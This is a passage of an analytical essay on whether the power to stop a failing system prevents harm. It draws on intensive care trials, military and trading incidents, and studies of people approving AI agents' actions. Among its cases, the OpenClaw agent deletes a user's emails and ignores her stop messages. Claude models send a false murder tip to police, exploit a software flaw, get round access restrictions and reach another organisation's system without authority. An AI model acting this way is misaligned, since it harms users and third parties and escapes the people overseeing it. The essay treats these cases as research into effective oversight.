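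Part of the fall in intensive care deaths may reflect patients dying on a ward instead. Before the service began, 6 of 630 patients (about 1 percent) died in the hospital after leaving the unit. Afterwards, 69 of 2,193 (about 3 percent) did. The death rate for the hospital as a whole fell only from about 9 to 7 percent, which could be due to chance.

### Pooled results for authority and advice

Most of the case for giving remote staff authority to treat comes from *Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay* (Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021). It combined 20 studies with 477,637 patients and separated services whose remote staff could make treatment decisions from those whose staff only advised. Where remote staff could decide, the risk of dying in intensive care was 0.82 times the risk under ordinary care (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.94).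 If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that is 18 fewer deaths. Where remote staff only advised, the paper found no advantage. Stays in intensive care were about 0.8 days shorter with authority and about 0.3 days longer with advice alone.

If studies find a significant benefit when the remote team has authority to treat and no significant benefit when it can only advise, that doesn't establish that the two differ, because the estimate for advice may just be imprecise. For example, a 2012 meta-analysis grouped studies by how closely the remote team watched patients, regardless of what the team was allowed to do. Continuous monitoring of patients' data was associated with a statistically significant risk ratio of 0.78 for death in intensive care. Remote consultation without continuous monitoring had a lower ratio, 0.64, but it was not significant. That estimate came from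 only three studies with 2,142 patients, and its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 2.07. A direct test detected no difference between the more and less intensive services.

The 2012 analysis had too little data to rule out even a large effect of closer watching, so the two meta-analyses together don't show that authority matters and closer watching doesn't. Services that watch continuously are probably more likely to have authority than those that give an opinion at set times, so the benefit that Kalvelage and colleagues found might come partly from the watching. Their result on length of stay is unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for authority and advice don't overlap, but differences between the hospitals could still explain it.

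The benefit also appears mainly in deaths within intensive care. Essay and colleagues (2023), in *Managed Critical Care*, point out that the same meta-analysis showed little benefit in hospital mortality, which is harder to change just by moving patients to another ward. Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025), in *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, object that Kalvelage and colleagues combined results that were adjusted for differences between patients and results that were not. Carina Benstoem, an author of both reviews, is criticising her own earlier method.

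### When the sickest patients get the most authority

Essay and colleagues found the opposite pattern in records from US hospitals where bedside doctors had assigned patients to one of three levels of remote authority: emergencies only, emergencies and best practices, or full authority. Of 82,049 patients with an assigned level, they analysed the 69,922 who stayed at one level throughout. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other factors, patients at the two higher levels had 1.25 times the odds of dying compared with those at the emergencies-only level.

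The likely reason is confounding by severity. Doctors may hand more power to the remote team when a patient worries them, and such patients are more likely to die whatever anyone does. Some invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose full authority cuts every patient's risk of death by a fifth, but doctors grant it mostly for the gravely ill:

| | Full authority | Limited authority |
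|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 48 of 300 die (16%) | 20 of 100 die (20%) |
| Less ill | 4 of 100 die (4%) | 25 of 500 die (5%) |
| All patients | 52 of 400 die (13%) | 45 of 600 die (7.5%) |

Full authority helps both kinds of patient, but in the bottom row it appears to nearly double the death rate. Comparing equally ill patients removes this error only if the records include whatever worried the doctors.

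The records that Essay and colleagues used may not capture how sick the patients were. Severity scores on admission were similar at all three levels, so they suspect that patients under broader authority were getting worse during their stay. That is plausible but doesn't fit well with their method, because they excluded 12,127 patients whose level changed, including anyone whose doctor raised it in response to a decline. Severity could explain the result only if doctors often sensed trouble that the admission score missed, and the database doesn't record their reasons for choosing a level. The data also can't establish Essay and colleagues' conclusion that more remote involvement does not harm patients, because confounding that could hide a benefit could also exaggerate or hide a harm.

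Differences between hospitals cause a similar problem. Essay and colleagues note that one hospital might give the remote team full authority over a patient, while another would allow only emergency treatment for the same patient, and their analysis doesn't adjust for the hospital. A hospital that hands over authority may have few specialists of its own, which would make authority look worse than it is, or staff who are unusually willing to work with outsiders, which would make it look better. Such willingness could inflate the benefit in the meta-analysis by Kalvelage and colleagues, since the studies of authority and of advice took place in different hospitals.

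Results vary widely between hospitals. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* cites research on more than 500 US hospitals in which mortality fell overall with remote intensive care, but the fall was statistically significant in only a minority of the hospitals that adopted it. Advice without the authority to treat may be enough in some places. *An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU* reports lower mortality after one health system introduced continuous remote care, although the on-site doctor made the final decision on treatment. That comparison was unadjusted, so it can't show that the advice caused the difference.

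### Randomised trials of remote support

Assigning remote support at random prevents doctors' worries and hospital habits from influencing which units get it. The TELESCOPE trial did this with 30 intensive care units in Brazil. Fifteen units got remote support and 15 continued as usual, with an algorithm keeping the two groups similar in size, severity of illness and past performance (Ranzani, Pereira and colleagues, 2022, *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial on adult general intensive care*).

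The trial found no benefit from remote support. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises trials, the 15,230 patients stayed an average of 8.1 days with remote support and 7.1 days without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Of the patients with remote support, 41.6 percent died in hospital, compared with 40.2 percent of those without it.

The remote doctors in TELESCOPE could only advise. On weekdays they joined the local team by video, reviewed each patient and recommended what to do next. They also met local managers each month to discuss the unit's performance. They did not monitor patients continuously, so if someone got worse on a Friday night, the next scheduled remote visit was on Monday. The trial is good evidence about scheduled advice in Brazilian public hospitals, but it provides little evidence about live monitoring and did not test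 the effect of giving remote doctors authority to treat.

Local staff accepted 74 percent of the 151,723 recommendations, which casts doubt on the idea that remote advice fails because staff ignore it. Authority to insist on the rest might have changed little, unless the rejected recommendations included the most important ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't guarantee that it will help, or that a strained hospital can carry it out. Nearly three-quarters of the patients arrived after the Covid-19 pandemic began, which may have made any benefit harder to detect.

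Pscheidl and colleagues found only two other randomised trials, both in Germany. In each, every unit started with ordinary care and switched to remote support at a randomly chosen time. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* (dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues, 2026) reports that the remote programme in one of them, the ERIC trial in Berlin, made hospitals follow recommended practices more closely. But patients were about as likely to die within 180 days with the programme as without it.

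In the other German trial, 9.8 percent of patients died in intensive care under remote support, compared with 4.2 percent under ordinary care. The trial randomized when each unit could start using remote support, but staff then used it mainly for sicker patients, so severity confounded the comparison. Adjusting for hospital, age and severity lowered the odds ratio from about 2.5 to 1.28, which was no longer significant.

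Pscheidl and colleagues reviewed 26 studies with about 2.2 million patients. They rated the certainty of the evidence on deaths as very low and considered the studies too different to pool. All 26 compared remote care with ordinary care, and none compared one form of remote care with another. Remote staff both advised and made treatment decisions in 12 studies, and only advised in seven. Pscheidl and colleagues think full authority may have more effect than advice alone, but the one study they classify as giving full authority was about a pharmacist who managed patients' sedation.

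### Randomising the authority

A decisive trial would have the same remote team watch the same kinds of data during the same hours in every unit, and would randomise whether the team could only notify the bedside staff or could also order treatment. Hawkins, Lilly and colleagues (2016), in *ICU Telemedicine Co-Management Methods and Length of Stay*, studied similar arrangements in units served by a single remote centre, but did not assign them at random. They also measured the share of all orders that came from the remote team. A trial would need that measure, because the authority to treat can't have much effect if the team doesn't use it.

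Researchers should randomize whole units instead of individual patients, since a remote doctor with different powers at neighbouring beds could easily confuse which powers apply to which patient. They should count every patient in the unit, including those the remote team never dealt with, to avoid the problem in the German trial. All the units could start with notification only and gain authority to treat in a random order.

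TELESCOPE 2 used this kind of staggered start in 25 Brazilian units from January 2024 to January 2026. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices in intensive care* (Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger package of daily rounds, support from remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists, and quality meetings. The remote staff still make recommendations to the local team, and the study compares the package with no remote support, so even a clear success would not show what authority to treat adds.

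A trial of authority to treat would have to be very large to detect an effect on deaths. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10 to 9 percent would require about 27,000 patients, even if each patient were randomly assigned separately. Assigning whole units would require considerably more, because patients in the same unit share staff and routines. Pscheidl and colleagues estimate that TELESCOPE's 15,230 patients provided about as much information on deaths in intensive care as 1,505 independent patients. The time from an alert to treatment would be easier to study, and authority should affect it more directly. A faster response would not prove that more patients survived, but authority would be less likely to save lives if it made no difference to response times.

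### Decision rights over AI agents

The effect of decision rights, meaning who may act on what the monitor sees, carries over to AI. Two companies could receive the same alerts from the same monitoring software, but in the first, the person who sees an alert can pause the agent, while in the second, she has to persuade the team that runs it. The evidence from intensive care gives some reason to expect better results in the first company, but it is too confounded to prove this.

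The 18 percent lower risk of death in intensive care is no guide to how many harmful runs a stop button would prevent. An intensivist knows a great deal about how patients deteriorate and which treatments help, and trained staff at the bedside carry out her orders. A person overseeing an AI agent may have only seconds to respond and may not know which action would help.

Confounding by severity could also mislead companies that study their own incidents. It makes sense to give human monitors the most power over the riskiest agents, such as those that can move money. If those agents still cause more incidents than the rest, a simple comparison will make the power to stop them look useless or even harmful. A company would learn more by comparing agents that do similar work, and ideally by choosing at random which of them the monitors may pause.

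## Incidents in which someone could see but not stop the harm

Unlike the intensive care studies, which compare death rates across thousands of patients, investigations of single incidents can show where the response to an emergency failed, because investigators reconstruct who saw what and when. In each of the five incidents below, a person or a computer detected signs of a failure, but nobody acted on them in time.

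### Analysts who could only report

On 21 February 2010, a US helicopter fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) states that the vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, whom US forces had mistaken for insurgents. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

A Predator drone crew near Las Vegas had tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. Analysts in Florida watched the same video. They could send the crew messages but could not tell anyone to hold fire. The commander of a Special Forces team on the ground made that decision. He was seven miles from the vehicles, couldn't see them, and relied on what the drone crew told him.

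Observers spotted two children near the vehicles, but the crew led the commander to believe that everyone inside was an armed insurgent. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack, found that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted command posts in Afghanistan for not analysing the crew's reports and warning the commander that the vehicles were not a threat.

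There was plenty of time to stop this attack. The commander had waited for hours to see how the situation developed, and a doubt could have reached him within minutes. A sharper picture or a faster link to Florida would have made little difference, because the analysts' warnings still had to go through a crew that had already made up its mind. Each extra person in the chain reduces the chance that a warning gets through. If a crew passes on half of the warnings it receives and a commander acts on four-fifths of those, the analysts prevent only 40 percent of the mistakes they notice.

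The analysts might not have prevented the attack even if they had had the authority to stop it. Intercepted messages described insurgents massing to attack the US and Afghan force, and that might have swayed the analysts too. But the helicopter crew, who could see the vehicles and controlled the weapons, stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present. By then the first missiles had hit. The crew may also have had a better view than anyone watching by video, so their authority may not fully explain why they reacted so quickly.

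### Emails that nobody had to read

The stock trading firm Knight Capital received its warnings directly and had full control of the system that was failing. It still lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

- From 27 July, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
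- At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error in the order router. It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened.
- At 9:30 a.m. the market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders that no customer had asked for.
- About 45 minutes later, Knight stopped the orders. It had made 4 million trades by then.

The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter was supposed to signal to Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling long after it had filled them.

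The emails included the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had 89 minutes to read one and find the server that the technician had missed. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the loss. Knight would have had to assign a specific person to read them, since people who receive a group message can easily leave it to each other.

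After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge volume of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their main monitoring tool couldn't block orders, gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits, so users had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected shares from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from.

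Knight could have disconnected the router, but it had no guidance on when to do so. Its technology staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Like the air traffic controllers who debated when to step in, they knew something was wrong but didn't know which intervention would help.

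Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during trading. If the loss built up steadily, disconnecting the router after ten minutes would have avoided more than three-quarters of it. Hesitation was understandable, because the router handled at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares and a needless shutdown would have been costly. An automatic limit would have spared the staff that decision. One of Knight's trading groups already had a limit that shut down some of its trading when losses passed a set level, but the firm had nothing similar for the router.

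### Stop messages that didn't stop the agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved.

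The programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog Yue's posts about what followed (Willison, 2026). A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue's test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, so she could learn little from the weeks of success there about how the agent would handle the real one. The real inbox was large enough, and she explained that compaction lost her instruction to wait, after which the agent began deleting emails.

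Yue was following the agent on her phone. Her screenshot shows that she asked it at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, told it at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep going until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini running the agent and stopped it there.

Yue owned the account, noticed the deletions as they happened and knew she wanted to stop them, but her messages had no effect. Her posts don't fully explain why. The model may have received the messages and continued anyway, or they may have waited in a queue while the harness finished commands it already had. Training models to obey stop messages more reliably would help only in the first case, while a stop that acts directly on the harness would help in both.

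It is also unclear how much she lost. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the number of deleted emails in the "hundreds", but an AI wrote the summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Both entries trace back to Yue's account, so neither independently confirms it. One command in the screenshot refers to moving emails to the trash, and email services usually keep trashed messages for a few weeks, so she may have been able to restore them.

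### A child on the video

On 29 August 2021, during the US evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike on a car killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. The car posed no threat, but the people involved in the strike believed it was about to be used to attack the airport, where a bombing three days earlier had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, they based this belief mainly on intelligence and on eight hours of watching the car and its occupants.

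Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, told reporters that the video showed a child in the target area about two minutes before the strike, although a viewer could easily have missed the child. Unlike the analysts in Florida, the people running this strike could have called it off, but they didn't recognise what was on the screen.

How long the team had to prevent the strike depends on which sign of the mistake counts as the first. The team had two minutes to notice the child, tell whoever controlled the weapon and hold fire, but it had most of the eight hours if the count starts when it first misread an ordinary movement of the car as suspicious. Said blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs, along with errors in carrying out the strike and breakdowns in communication. Watching for longer does little to correct that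 bias, because a team that already suspects a car can read each new stop as further proof.

The investigators recommended reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike and adopting procedures to counter confirmation bias. One such procedure could be to give someone the sole task of looking for evidence that the target is innocent. That person would need a direct line to whoever decides whether to strike, or they would be in the same position as the analysts in Florida.

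### A false tip in the records

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

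The test instructions were meant to prevent real-world effects. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes from Anthropic's report, says the instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only whether Claude had followed these rules might therefore have passed this run.

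Anthropic found the fake murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it to Philadelphia police, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. These dates come from the police, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also had a copy of the tip, but didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, because their website had marked it as spam and it never reached the centre that vets tips.

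The spam filter probably prevented whatever harm the tip might have done, although nobody had noticed that an AI model wrote it. If the tip had got through, there might still have been time to act. Claude submitted the form in moments, but a false tip does its damage later, when detectives spend time on it or contact the victim's family. If Anthropic had reviewed its records every evening, it could have phoned the police the next morning and withdrawn the tip. A daily review can prevent harm that develops this slowly, but a review after ten weeks usually can't.

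The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It shut down the test that produced the tip and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Cutting off access works whether or not anyone notices a problem.

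An earlier and more serious incident took even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was mistakenly connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 records missed this case because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while preparing records for an outside evaluator.

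### What a handful of cases can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular breakdown can happen. Yue's experience shows that a user who sees an agent misbehaving cannot always stop it by telling it to stop. Such cases also suggest tests a company could run, such as sending a stop command to an agent during a long job, or planting a harmless error message to see whether anyone responds.

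Incident reports can't show how often monitoring fails, because they leave out the times it worked. If two companies' agents each cause ten harmful incidents in a year, a list of incidents would make the companies look the same, even if monitors stopped 990 of 1,000 failures at one company and only ten of 20 at the other. Perez's finding that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of reported AI incidents has the same weakness, since a failure that someone stops immediately is seldom reported.

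The incidents that become public are also unusual. Armies investigate strikes that kill many civilians, and regulators investigate huge losses. Yue's story spread partly because her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic chose to publish its incidents, but another company with the same problems might not have. Failures that nobody noticed are missing from the public record, so public cases probably understate how often monitors overlook something.

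After it found the January incident, Anthropic came closer to a proper count by searching about 481 million records with an automatic filter and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. The search found the four serious incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a failure rate, because many of the runs in this deliberately broad search probably gave Claude no way to reach an outside system, and nobody knows how many incidents the filter or Claude missed. The search also provides little information about less severe incidents. Anthropic published the result on 9 September and discovered the false police tip 19 days later.

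Hindsight also distorts judgments about the individual cases. An investigator who knows that children died will search the video for a child, while the people watching it live were looking for an attacker. Said acknowledges this in his findings, writing, "What is clear now, is understandably less so in real-time". A fairer test would be to show the footage to analysts who don't know what happened, mixed with similar footage in which no child appears, and count how many report seeing a child.

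How obvious a warning the 97 emails at Knight were that morning depends on how many similar emails the staff received on ordinary days. If harmless batches arrived on 50 days a year, someone would have had to investigate 50 false alarms to catch the real one. Even so, given the size of the loss, checking every batch would have been worthwhile if it took a few hours of a technician's time. Hindsight may make the staff look more careless than they were, but it doesn't undermine the SEC's conclusion that the firm needed a procedure.

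Which failure to blame is also a matter of judgement. The SEC noted that Knight could also have averted its loss by having a second technician check the installation, in which case nobody would have needed to read the emails. In Uruzgan, better work by the command posts might have made up for the drone crew's reporting. The people assigning blame may have a stake in the answer, too. The US military investigated both of its own strikes, Anthropic investigated its own models, and Yue described her own mistake. The SEC was an outside investigator, but Knight settled the case without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them.

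## Measurements of people overseeing AI agents

Usage records and experiments give a better idea than public incidents of how often people fail to stop a misbehaving agent. Nearly all the people in the studies below could block or correct the agent's actions, so the results help show whether that power is enough by itself.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked for approval before each action, but users could switch on automatic approval and interrupt it if something looked wrong.

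People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted about 9 percent of the agent's turns, while people with around ten sessions interrupted about 5 percent. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the typical one lasted 45 seconds.

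One explanation is complacency of the kind seen in the flight simulator. Anthropic favors the explanation that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when it matters. The main evidence for this is the rise in interruptions, since users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

Interruptions could also rise because more sessions use automatic approval. A person who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one, but under automatic approval she has to interrupt. Suppose each setting has its own fixed interruption rate. The overall rate would rise from 5 to 9 percent as automatic sessions go from 20 to 40 percent of the total only if people interrupted about 1 percent of the time under manual approval and 21 percent under automatic approval. That gap seems too wide for the setting to explain the whole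 rise. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Many interruptions also had little to do with catching failures. In about a third, users supplied missing context or corrected the agent, but 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help.

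*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57 percent watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. Developers who granted their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they used no more safeguards than the rest. This gives some support to the complacency reading, because developers who were supervising selectively might be expected to make up for the added autonomy with closer checks on risky actions or with other safeguards.

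Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving the agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the code won't reveal that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. These figures are self-reported, though, and approving a routine web request without close review can be sensible.

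To tell whether experienced users are selective or complacent, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions people stop in time at each level of experience. With users' consent, a company could plant harmless test actions in real sessions, such as an attempt to delete a decoy file. Selective users should let trivial errors pass but stop at least as many serious ones as beginners do, while complacent users should miss more of both, especially after a long run of successes. Randomly assigning the approval setting would also separate its effect from the habits of the people who choose it.

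### A dangerous command at the approval prompt

An approval prompt blocks a command until a person approves it, so she has full authority to stop the command and as much time as she wants. If she approves a dangerous command, the cause can't be a stop mechanism that failed or too little time to react.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment on such prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

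The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The size of the effect is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked through quickly may also have reached more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because the testers missed about 83 percent of the commands even early in a session.

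An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. An engineer with access to her company's live database would probably read more carefully, so 13.6 percent may be too low for the cases that matter most. Anthropic was also comparing two options in its own product, and it published the comparison when announcing that one would become the default. The figure would be more trustworthy if an outside group repeated the test with its own choice of commands on people's real projects.

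A high block rate also means little without the rate of false stops, because a check that blocked everything would have a block rate of 100 percent. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company warned against using the check in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised people to review changes to such systems themselves.

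Records of real use support the experiment's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own setting and may approve by hand when the work is riskier, so this comparison has the same weakness as the intensive care records.

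Even with these doubts, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to dismiss, and the experiment shows that the power to stop an agent prevents little harm if the person overseeing it rarely notices a problem. In the earlier example of ten harmful runs a week, a person who could stop every one of them but noticed only 13.6 percent would prevent about 1.4 harms, slightly fewer than the 1.6 prevented by the monitor who noticed 80 percent but needed thirty minutes to respond.

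### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one in a thousand commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to say no. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may simply prefer another approach. But a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, at a point when changing course is still easy. Most permission prompts, by contrast, show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative format.

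A command can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a setup script that could contain anything. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports involved both).

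Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands through without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, so these figures don't prove that users trust the agent.

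Clearer prompts would probably help, but an experiment with people from outside the software industry suggests they wouldn't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language.

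People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven that exceeded the request, spending about eight seconds on each decision. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that exceeded the request. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the seven, so people still let nearly half of them through.

Some of those approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The 12 who let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet are harder to defend, although no real timesheet was at risk in the simulation. People may be happy to accept an action they didn't request, so the study is a better measure of how well they keep an agent to its task than of how well they prevent harm.

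### Mistakes that look like finished work

A dangerous command is visible in the prompt, but many of an agent's errors are harder to see, such as code that runs but gives the wrong answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such errors. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic tests supplied with the task, and in two it passed those tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

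They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was as poor a guide to their performance as the air traffic controllers' ratings of their own awareness.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required tests. But in 23 of these, the extra checking was general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund could not expose this defect. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero. In five cases, the participant produced a result that revealed the defect but did not recognise it.

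Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People with more experience of agents did no better than the rest. This is a reason to doubt that long use of Claude Code makes someone good at spotting its mistakes, even if they have become quicker to interrupt it.

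Feedback may help people fix hidden defects. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice could explain some of that. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so it is uncertain how quickly the effect fades.

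### Complete logs and useful cues

Someone who wants to check an agent's method has to read a record of what it did, which can be long. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson et al., 2025) describes a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at an ordinary speed would take about half an hour, longer than many people would need to look up the answer.

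*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses this example to argue that complete logs are a poor basis for oversight. Passi and Singh did their own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test how well AI agents do ordinary scientific tasks. The laboratory team reviews each run afterwards, so the fieldwork is better evidence of what people need to see than of whether they could react in time.

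In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to stand for all of them. Its final figures were still close enough to the right answer to pass, because that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

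Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning that a display should highlight the few signs that reveal a serious problem while someone can still fix it. The lead researcher showed them one such sign. When a fly walks, its left and right front legs swing alternately, so a plot of the two should show opposite waves. If it doesn't, he can see within seconds that something has already gone wrong and that there is no point in reading further.

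Such a cue can miss errors in the same task. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The waves still alternate and the plot looks plausible, but the labels no longer match the movement. A cue catches the failures its designer thought of, while the rest remain in the log, which few people will read.

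Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display based on a similar idea. They first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of those users noticed.

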